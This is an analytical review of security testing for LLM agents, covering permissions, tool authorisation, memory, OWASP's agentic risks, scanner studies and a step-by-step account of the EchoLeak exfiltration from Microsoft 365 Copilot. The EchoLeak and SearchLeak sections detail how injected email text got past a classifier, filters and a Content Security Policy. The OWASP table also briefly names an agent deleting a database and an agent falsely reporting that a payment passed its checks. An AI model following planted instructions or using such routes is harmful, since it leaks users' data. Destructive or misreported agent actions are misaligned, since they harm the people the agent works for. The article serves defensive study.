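# Security testing of permissions, memory and tool authorisation in LLM agents

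## How LLM agents hold authority, and what each kind of security test examines

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. A tool is any function, service or command that the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or issues a refund. Coding assistants, browser assistants and customer service systems now work this way, and they act with real credentials on real accounts. Security testing therefore has to examine the agent's code and also establish whether an outsider can get the agent to use its access for the outsider's purposes.

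*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent work in a project folder and asks it to summarise recent GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own access to files, shell and network, so each step goes through as an ordinary local action, and the logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls. No component malfunctions in this example, and Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, likewise assumes that the machines, interfaces and workflows operate correctly and that the risk comes from what an over-privileged agent does with them.

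Code scanners and penetration tests were developed to find programmers' mistakes that let attackers in. They still find such mistakes in agents, but whether they find other kinds of failure depends on where an agent's authority is held and what each method examines.

### The agent loop

At the start of each turn of the loop, the host program, which is the ordinary code around the model, gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model outputs a structured call that names a tool and gives its arguments. The host program executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs another call or ends the task with an answer.

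*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so both searches and payments count. It also cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools.

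In conventional distributed software, programmers fix in code which function can call which. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent instead assembles its control flow at run time, from text that mixes instructions with observations. The user names a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. For example, an agent asked for a report based on approved records may process them locally or upload them to a hosted service, and uploading discloses them to another party.

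LLM agent systems hold authority, or trust that can affect how authority is used, in four places. Permissions are standing abilities to use a tool or resource, and they may belong to the agent, its user or a service account (a login for software rather than a person). Tool authorisation is the decision, made when the agent calls a tool, about whether policy allows that call for that user and task. Memory is information that the agent stores and later reads back, within a session or across sessions. Messages between agents can hand work from one agent to another, and the receiving agent may act on the request with permissions that the sender lacks.

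Memory and messages grant no authority by themselves. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may approve one. A retrieved document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply evidence of who the right recipient is, but neither has the authority to approve a wider disclosure. Once in the model's context, however, both are simply text. Text saved to memory can influence a payment days after the conversation that put it there has ended.

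### Permission and authorisation

Suppose a customer service agent can issue refunds because its service account has that permission in the payment system. If a customer asks for a refund on someone else's order, the payment system would accept the agent's call even though this customer should not get the refund. An authorisation check would compare the order's owner, its date and the amount with the shop's rules before the agent sends the call. Without such a check, whether the refund is issued depends on the model's judgement.

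Surapani and colleagues argue that this judgement cannot serve as the check. A model's choice of tool is a proposal, and some component outside the model must still establish who is asking, decide whether policy allows the call and block it if not. Common credentials provide little of this check. For example, OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, expresses permissions as scopes such as email.send, which does not specify a recipient or task, or limit the content.

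It is hard to decide where to put the check. A check close to the model can use the task and the conversation, but it misses any call that takes another path. A check at the service that performs the operation is much harder to bypass, but that service often receives only a valid credential, with no information about the task.

One job can also cross several trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. In Zhou and Zhang's report-writing example, an agent needs access to read the records, permission to disclose them to a hosted processor, and authority to share the draft with a reviewing agent. Final delivery has its own conditions on content and recipient.

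### Effective authority and the shared service account

The intended rule is that an agent's effective authority is the overlap of what the agent, the user and the task allow:

effective authority = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's scope

Suppose the refund agent may refund any order up to £200, the customer may claim only on her own orders, and the task concerns one of her orders, which cost £60. The overlap of these three limits is a refund of at most £60 on that order.

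Several vendors and protocol designers publish versions of this rule, but they disagree about its terms. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app*, from a company that sells identity software, intersects the permissions of the agent, the user and the resource. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) intersects the permissions of every actor in a chain of delegation, so each hand-over can remove permissions but never add any. ATH Protocol's *Scope intersection*, the documentation of a little-known protocol, includes the task most directly. It intersects what the service operator approved, what the user consented to and what the agent requested for the task. Because the agent makes that request itself, an attacker who controls its next step can make it request everything the operator and the user allow. The task therefore limits a hijacked agent only if something other than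 the model defines the task.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) compares two ways an agent receives authority. A user can delegate it, or an organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. A shared service account is a crude form of the second, in which the user's own permissions no longer limit what the agent can do. Goel describes an enterprise assistant that serves developers across an organisation under one set of company credentials. A developer without access to a certain repository can ask the assistant for its contents, and the assistant can fetch them because the company credentials allow it. The repository's access control works correctly, since the account it checks has permission. Anyone who takes over a single employee's login gains the same access.

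Separate identities help with part of this. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends them partly so that audit logs distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Even with separate identities, the service must still identify the user the agent is acting for, so that it can include that user's permissions in the overlap.

Delegation from the user restores that term but can leave the task's scope unrestricted. If a user connects an agent to GitHub using a classic access token with the broad "repo" scope, the agent gains roughly 40 tools, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Sixteen of them can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can reach. On-behalf-of tokens, which record that a program acts for a named user, are more precise. However, *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that they settle authorisation when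 the issuer creates the token, and neither compute a narrower scope each time work passes to another agent nor take account of what the agent has already done. That history matters because operations that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. If a policy allows an agent to read a sensitive file and to send email, no rule about either operation alone will stop the agent from reading the file and then sending an email.

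### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where the model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or tool result.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up as part of a database command. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next.

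Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards this as a property of the technology. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the usual countermeasures (detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions above data, and marking which text is data) as attempts to overlay a distinction that the model inherently lacks. It recommends that designers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The NCSC also says that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

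Surapani and colleagues accept that models trained to rank instructions by their source propose fewer unauthorised actions. They object that such a model's compliance is probabilistic and that nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input.

A small experiment by Goel shows that an agent can stay within its task on one run and exceed it on the next, even with an identical set-up. The agent was built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, and had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond its task. It did so in 90% of runs when a repository file contained injected instructions. In a scenario where file tools would have sufficed, it used the more powerful shell in 40% of runs. These results can't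 be used to estimate how commercial products behave, because the agent was minimal and each scenario was run only ten times.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for a party who lacks that authority. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to produce a side effect, such as a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent but drops the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service authenticates the caller correctly but cannot detect that the instruction came from an email and not from the user.

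The invoice attack can work even when the agent has no more authority than its user. The problem is usually described more narrowly. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes an agent with higher privileges than its user. But suppose the user is entitled to make payments. The payment is still theft, because the email's sender has no authority at all. Only the task, which was to summarise, rules the payment out. A test that checked whether the agent stays within its user's permissions would therefore pass this agent.

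### The ten OWASP risks

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The labels, ASI01 to ASI10, refer to the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list. The release post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links each of six entries to a known incident or exploit. For the other four, the table uses illustrative scenarios from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders.

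| Number | Risk | What goes wrong | Incident, exploit or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes the agent's objective | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent inherits credentials or roles it should not have | Scenario: a GitHub token leaks to a lower-privilege agent |
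| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or agents bring in malicious behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT remote code execution |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Scenario: a fake agent registers as a trusted peer |
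| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Scenario: a false alert makes defence agents shut systems down |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve harm | Scenario: an agent wrongly reports that a payment passed its checks |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit database deletion |

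One attack often falls under several entries. In the invoice case, the email changes the agent's goal (ASI01), the payment tool does harm while working normally (ASI02), and the finance agent acts with authority that the read-only task did not include (ASI03).

### What each method examines

Static analysis, or code scanning, searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. A typical check is whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous function, for example whether text from a web form flows into a database command. In the refund agent, a scanner could find a tool that builds such a command from an unchecked order number. The scanner examines paths through the code, but the decision to refund a particular customer's order is not in the code, because it comes from the model's output at run time.

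Dynamic scanning tests the running application. The scanner sends malformed or hostile requests and checks the responses for signs of a fault, such as an error message, a long delay or a script that comes back unfiltered. If a polite message gets an agent to refund a stranger's order, both the request and the reply are well-formed, so the scanner can miss the fault.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. Human testers can combine weaknesses, write their own injections and recognise when a normal-looking reply is a breach. If the scope includes the chat window but not the mailbox the agent reads, testers may not try indirect injection by email. The number of attempts also matters, because the model's behaviour varies. If an injection has an independent one-in-five chance of working on each run, a tester who tries it three times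 has about an even chance of never seeing it work (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that no static analysis or bounded test suite can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs and new combinations of tools. They base this on the structure of such systems and do not test it by experiment. A finite set of tests cannot prove ordinary software safe either, but the problem is greater for agents because much more of their behaviour is determined only at run time.

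In threat modelling, a team starts from a system's design and works out what can go wrong and what to do about it. OWASP takes four standard questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for the practice.

1. "What are we working on?" The team draws a data-flow diagram, with the users and outside systems, the processes, the data stores, the flows between them and the trust boundaries that those flows cross.
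2. "What can go wrong?" The team goes through the diagram and looks for threats to each part, often with a checklist.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Possible answers include a new check, a human approval step, the removal of a tool or a decision to accept the risk.
4. "Did we do a good enough job?" The team compares its model with the real system and with what testing turns up.

STRIDE, the best-known checklist for finding threats, has six categories. For the refund agent, spoofing would be a caller posing as another customer. Tampering would be a change to the agent's memory or to the refund policy it consults. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action and the records cannot show whether they did it, as when every refund appears under the same service account. Information disclosure would be a reply that contains another customer's address. Denial of service could be a flood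 of requests that exhausts the agent's budget. Elevation of privilege would be a customer getting the agent to use a permission meant for staff.

These categories predate LLM agents, and OWASP warns that practitioners must extend STRIDE or map it to AI vulnerabilities. For example, the sender of the invoice email altered nothing and impersonated nobody, but the result was still an elevation of privilege. A team that checks the diagram one component at a time can miss this unless the diagram shows email text flowing into the component that chooses tools. OWASP points to MAESTRO, a layered extension of STRIDE for agents, but OWASP's own guide follows no single methodology, partly because methodologies can put newcomers off.

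A team can do all this before anyone has written code. It can also hold a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion of an attack or incident that doesn't touch the live system. Both methods produce plausible attacks, but someone still has to test whether they work. Each also rests on an assumption that may not hold for an agent.

| Method | Object examined | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code | Dangerous behaviour appears as a path in the code |
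| Dynamic scanning | Responses of the running application to test requests | A fault produces a recognisably bad response |
| Penetration test | The running system, within an agreed scope and time | The scope includes the channels an attacker would use, and a limited number of attempts will expose a weakness |
| Threat modelling, including tabletop work | The design, usually as a data-flow diagram | The diagram matches the real system, and the participants can think of the attack |

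## EchoLeak: data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot while each component worked as designed

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, its name for an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal an organisation's private data by emailing one of its employees. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The employee only had to keep using Copilot, and did not have to open the email or click on anything. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

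Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rated it at 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores with their components. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component into resources under a separate authority, and NIST judged that it did not.

### How the data got out

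Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, it searches that person's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds the relevant text to the model's input along with the question. An outsider cannot query Copilot but can email an employee, which adds the email to the material Copilot searches.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the first-hand account from Aim's research team. The researchers could not know what the employee would ask, so they wrote one long email in many sections. Each section had a heading on a likely topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Retrieval systems commonly cut long texts into chunks and index each one separately, so a question on any of these topics could bring the instructions into the model's input.

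Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. The email got past it because the attacker addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions directed Copilot's model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and append it to the address of a server the attacker controlled.

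Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing them. Chat assistants format text in Markdown, a simple markup language that also allows reference-style links, which put the label in one place and the address in another. The filter missed these links, but the employee still had to click one for the attack to work. Markdown images are written in almost the same way as links, and browsers load them automatically, so an image address could send the data out as soon as the answer appeared.

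The Copilot page also had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The list left out the attacker's server but included Microsoft's Teams domains, and a service on one of them would fetch any web address that a caller supplied. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the request. An earlier version of the attack relayed the data through SharePoint, but required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not cite it as a source.

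The press article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot reading the attacker's email while it scans the mailbox in the background. In Ravia's account, however, the email has no effect until a question leads Copilot to retrieve it. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim need not interact with anything the attacker sent, but must still ask Copilot something. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

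Copilot did not call a tool to send the data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material, points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. An authorisation check on each tool call would have found only searches that the employee was entitled to make.

### Disclosure and repair

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

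Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products, that customers needed to do nothing and that the flaw had affected none of them. Its statement did not describe the update. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some contexts.

Aim's publications differ on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page for customers, attributes the risk to Copilot's default configuration and says that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have kept the attacker's email from reaching Copilot, but Copilot would also have been unable to use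 emails from customers or suppliers.

### A review that passes every component

*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) shows how reviewers could approve an assistant of this kind by applying STRIDE to four components, one at a time. The review is an illustration by Schneider, a security architect, not a record of how Microsoft assessed Copilot.

- **Email ingestion.** The reviewer checks that access to the mailbox requires authentication and is limited to the right mailbox, and that the usual checks on senders are running. The attacker's message passes, because it is an ordinary email from outside and the mail system is supposed to deliver it.
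- **Retrieval.** The reviewer checks that the search filters what it takes in and does not simply trust what it finds. In EchoLeak the employee also had permission to read both the email and the internal documents, so the search could properly return both.
- **Model call.** The reviewer checks who can call the model and who can change its standing instructions. Only employees could call Copilot, and in the attack it was an employee who asked the question.
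- **Tool connectors.** The reviewer checks that the agent can use only approved tools and that each tool enforces permissions. Copilot read nothing that the employee could not have read.

All four checks can work correctly and the data can still leak, because the fault is in the route that the email's text takes through the system. The text enters the same model input as confidential documents and then determines which address the browser contacts. None of the four components can stop this. The retrieval step has the sender's identity, but it finishes before the model writes anything. The browser later receives the full address, but no information that a stranger's email dictated it or that the characters at the end came from a confidential file.

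Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, which is a confused deputy. He proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", doubted that this needed its own name. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) argued that prompt injection has always worked this way. Ravia's definition still gives reviewers something concrete to check in a design, which is whether text from outside the organisation can direct the use of data from inside it.

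Schneider concludes that a team using STRIDE will miss EchoLeak if it analyses each component separately, but will find it if it analyses the attack path. That seems right, and it means STRIDE's categories are adequate here. A team that followed the email's text from one component to the next would reach the point where the browser displays the answer, where "information disclosure" is the obvious threat.

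However, his illustration makes the component review look cleaner than it need be, because its four components leave out the chat page. The data left the system from that page, where both the link filter and the CSP should have stopped it. A reviewer who listed the page as a fifth component would have had reason to ask which servers it could contact. Reddy and Gujral likewise recommend that reviews of AI products cover the surfaces that display model output as well as the interfaces that receive requests.

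### The lethal trifecta

A quicker test of a whole design comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published five days after the disclosure. It asks whether an agent combines three capabilities:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could get in front of the model;
3. a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

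If an agent has all three capabilities, an attacker who can plant text can make the agent collect the data and send it away. Schneider applies the test to every type of session an agent runs, and recommends changing the architecture to remove one capability from any session that has all three.

Copilot clearly had the first two capabilities, since a single question could draw on both confidential files and a stranger's email. The third, a way to send data out, is easier to miss, because a designer checking Copilot's tools for one that sends messages would not have found one. Willison's definition also includes any web request, even one that loads an image, and any link the user is given to click. By that definition, the chat page supplied the third capability.

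Even so, a team could have applied the test to Copilot and passed it, because Microsoft had put a link filter and a CSP on the outbound route. A designer who assumed that both worked would have marked the third capability as absent. The trifecta identifies which barriers a design depends on, but the team still has to test whether an attacker can bypass them.

Which capability to remove is mostly a commercial choice, since Copilot would have little purpose without private data. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet their own table of defences lists using only internal sources by default as failing to stop zero-click theft. They ran no experiments that could settle which is right.

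According to Willison, vendors usually block the routes by which stolen data could leave, and Microsoft's stated policy fits that pattern. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) accepted that some injections will succeed and said it designs its products so that those that do cause no harm. It distinguishes probabilistic defences such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Such a guarantee covers only the cases its rule covers, and Copilot's link filter, which was a fixed rule, missed one way of writing a link.

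The trifecta also covers only data theft. Microsoft treats unintended actions as a separate kind of harm, and an agent can take one without leaking private data. In the earlier invoice example, a planted instruction led to a payment. An agent that could pay invoices but not send information to outsiders would pass Willison's test and still be vulnerable to that attack.

### What an ordinary test could have found

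In his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider goes further and says that what went wrong "wasn't a bug". In his slides, he specifically rules out an injection vulnerability. But the official record classifies the flaw as CWE-74, the general category for injection, and Microsoft's summary there calls it "Ai command injection". Schneider could fairly answer that the category fits poorly, since it concerns software that fails to neutralise special characters or commands, and the email consisted of plain sentences.

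That defence does not cover the later steps. Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities, and cites the CSP bypass as a traditional one. Willison thinks Microsoft forgot to apply its link filter to Markdown's second format and allowed images from too wide a range of domains. He calls the Teams service an open redirect, an address that sends visitors on to any other address. Reddy and Gujral class it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. Web testers routinely look for both types of flaw.

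| Link in the chain | Control in the way | Could an ordinary test have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval places an outside email beside internal documents | User permissions, which allow both | No. The product is meant to do this, so only a design review would question it |
| The email passes the injection filter | A trained classifier | Not reliably. Blocking some phrasings is weak evidence about the rest |
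| The model carries out the email's instructions | Nothing certain to work | Only if testers may send email from outside and repeat each attempt |
| A reference-style link or image stays in the answer | Link filter | Yes, by trying every form that Markdown allows |
| The browser sends the data out through Teams | Content Security Policy | Yes, by checking what the services on the allowed domains will fetch |
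| The answer does not name the email | Copilot's references to its sources | Only as part of an injection test |

A tester could probably have found the gap in the link filter without an injection, by using an ordinary employee account to ask Copilot for a link or an image in each Markdown format and checking which ones the page displayed. Finding the relay through an allowed domain would have taken longer, and a test with a fixed number of days might have ended before the tester found one. Ravia's team examined the allowed domains one after another, in what he calls "tedious digging", and found the SharePoint route before the better one in Teams.

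Without the injection, the gap in the filter only lets a user load an outside image on request, which harms nobody. A tester might well report it as minor, and the owner might leave it unfixed. It becomes serious only when a stranger can choose the image's address and the model can add private data to it. A tester who had not thought of email as a way to instruct Copilot would have had no reason to connect the gap with the injection.

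The later steps had public precedents. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, had already described data leaving Microsoft's earlier chatbot through automatically loaded images. Willison (2023) summarised a similar attack on Google's chatbot Bard, in which the instructions arrived in a shared document. Google's CSP allowed images only from its own domains, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* found that those domains included Google Apps Script, where anyone can run a small program. An attacker could therefore collect the data at a Google address that the policy allowed.

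The same weakness appeared in Copilot again a year after EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks a link to Copilot's own search page. Copilot treats the search query in the link as instructions. While the answer is still appearing on the screen, the browser loads an image from it before the software that would disable the image has run. The image's address belongs to Bing, whose image search then sends a request from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's address. Taler notes that the timing flaw and the forged server request are long-established types of bug, and that the AI-specific part is the query that becomes an instruction. Microsoft has fixed this chain too.

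In describing its defences, Microsoft says it also looks for variants of the flaws people report. Ravia's article on EchoLeak had already listed all the domains from which the Copilot page could load images, including Bing.

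## What code scanners find and miss in agent applications

Development teams often run code scanners automatically on every change, long before a penetration test. In an agent application, a scanner can check the host program and the functions behind the tools for ordinary coding mistakes. However, much of the text that steers the model arrives only when the program runs, so the scanner cannot examine it.

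### Taint analysis

The simplest scanners search for function calls that are dangerous wherever they appear. Taint analysis also asks whether data from outside can reach such a call. It has four steps:

1. The scanner marks the sources, which are the places where untrusted data enters the program.
2. It follows that data through the code, from one variable or function to the next.
3. It looks for anything along the way that makes the data safe, such as a function that neutralises special characters.
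4. It reports a flaw if the data can reach a sink, meaning a function that can do harm with it, without passing such a safeguard.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) adapts these steps to Python agents. Its scanner treats function parameters, the model's replies and incoming web requests as sources. Its sinks include functions that run text as code, start another program or send a command to a database. Each finding gets a confidence score, which starts higher inside a tool (0.90) than elsewhere (0.55) because a model supplies the tool's input.

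### A refund tool that passes the scan

Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example gives refunds as store credit, using this tool:

```python
@tool
def refund_order(order_id: str) -> str:
    """Refund an order to the customer as store credit."""
    order = db.execute(
        "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,)
    ).fetchone()
    store_credit.add(session.customer_id, order.total)
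    return "Refunded"
```

A customer types a message, the model extracts the order number, and the host program calls the tool. The order number is a source and `db.execute` is a sink, so untrusted data reaches a dangerous function. But the question mark in the query is a placeholder that keeps the order number separate from the command, which prevents SQL injection. For queries like this, Agent Audit multiplies the finding's confidence score by 0.20, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.18. The scanner suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms.

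The scanner is right not to flag the query, which is safe. The flaw is that the tool doesn't check who owns the order, so any customer can name an order from any account and receive its value as credit. There is no reason for a general rule set to treat `store_credit.add` as a sink, since adding credit is the function's normal job. If the team made it a sink, the scanner would also need a rule defining what counts as a proper check before a refund.

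The missing check belongs in the tool's code or in the service behind it, where it applies regardless of what the model outputs. Here the query needs one more condition, `AND customer_id = ?`, with the value taken from `session.customer_id`, which the host program sets when the customer logs in. If the customer ID were an argument of the tool, the model would fill it in and an attacker could control it. A full check would also enforce the shop's other rules, such as not refunding the same order twice, which the tool currently allows.

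Putting the rule ("only refund the customer's own orders") in the tool's description would leave the decision to the model. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists this as a developer mistake, along with relying on the agent to restrict itself when the server should validate its inputs.

A scanner does not detect that the corrected tool is safer than the original, because both send a parameterised query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. They write in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that when security depends on who owns a resource, flawed code cannot be told apart from correct code unless someone supplies the intended policy.

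Ordinary web applications have this problem too. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, which Konstantinov and Iarlykanova wrote for a Black Hat Europe talk, contains 33 examples of flawed logic in Python web code, and the scanners' built-in rules detected none of them. In one example, the program checks the tip given in the web address but charges the tip given in the body of the request. A customer who sends 20 in the address and −50 in the body receives $50. The examples are training material, so this result does not estimate the detection rate for software in general.

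A team can write its own scanner rule, such as one requiring every function that adds credit to call a named ownership check first. The scanner can enforce it across thousands of files, but someone has to decide the rule is needed.

### What the source code leaves out

The refund tool's code lacks a condition that a reviewer could add. By contrast, *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), by Snyk, which sells code scanners, describes an agent whose two tools both work correctly. One fetches the logs of a failed software build, and the other posts a comment on a public issue page. An attacker submits a code change whose description asks the agent to include all keys and passwords from the logs in the comment. In Snyk's demonstration, the agent posts four secrets.

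In this agent, the logs reach the comment tool because the model reads them in another tool's output and then chooses to call the comment tool. No line of the agent's code passes them there. A scanner could treat everything the model outputs as tainted, but it would then have to report every tool that can publish anything.

**Prompts and tool descriptions** may also come from outside the code. An MCP server, a program that supplies tools through the protocol described earlier, sends its tool descriptions to the agent, and the server's operator can change them without touching the agent's code. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so the registry cannot show when one changes. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had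 changed what they advertised, and 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host.

Code scanners also miss **permissions set in a cloud console**. Goel describes an agent in a container that holds cloud credentials and can use them to open storage while it reads an untrusted repository. The code is the same whether those credentials open one storage folder or all of them. In his small experiment, the agent exposed secrets held in its environment in all ten undefended runs. Scanners can read permissions that a team keeps in files, but an administrator's change in the console doesn't appear in those files. Agent Audit, for example, checks nine formats of MCP configuration for problems such as overly broad file access.

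A scanner can find the functions that write and read memory and report that one of them stores outside text without checking it. But it cannot distinguish a stored delivery preference from a stored instruction to approve every refund. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest recording memory writes, tool arguments and permission decisions while the agent runs, then using those records to rank the scanner's findings.

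### Ordinary flaws in tool servers

Scanners find flaws that have a recognisable form in code. A typical example is command injection. Suppose a tool converts documents by inserting a file name into a command for the operating system's shell. If the name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell runs both. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out that the model is a new source of untrusted input for sinks (operations, such as shell calls, where such input is dangerous) that scanners already detect. In an early case, a calculator component in LangChain, a popular library for building agents, ran the model's output as program code. The public vulnerability catalogue rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

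Several studies from 2026 have measured how often scanners find such flaws. The most informative is the OpenClaw study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, because its test cases are flaws that the project had acknowledged and repaired. They ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the files affected by 446 security advisories, as those files stood before the repair. Semgrep matches patterns in the structure of code, and CodeQL turns a program into a database and can follow data between functions. They then added rules for agents, which they wrote using 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested on 217 later ones.

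Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit, alongside Semgrep and the Python scanner Bandit, on 22 samples that they had assembled themselves and that contained 42 flaws. Kraishan ran a scanner that matches text patterns over the code of 14,353 MCP servers and checked a sample of its findings by hand. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested whether Cisco's mcp-scanner, which reads a server's list of tools before the agent starts, could recognise servers that someone had tampered with.

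| Study | Material | Share of flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, general rules | 217 OpenClaw advisories | Semgrep Pro 21.7%, CodeQL 13.8%, both together 31.3% | Not measured |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues, with agent rules added | The same 217 advisories | Semgrep 66.8%, CodeQL 75.1% | 44 of 50 findings checked on current code |
| Zhang, Nian and Zhao | 42 flaws in 22 samples | Agent Audit 40, Semgrep 10, Bandit 11 | Agent Audit 6, the others none |
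| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 MCP servers | Unknown; 2 of 120 unflagged files contained a flaw | 129 of 294 findings checked |
| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* | Tool lists from about 1,900 agent sessions | 15.9% of tampered cases | 16.3% of clean cases |

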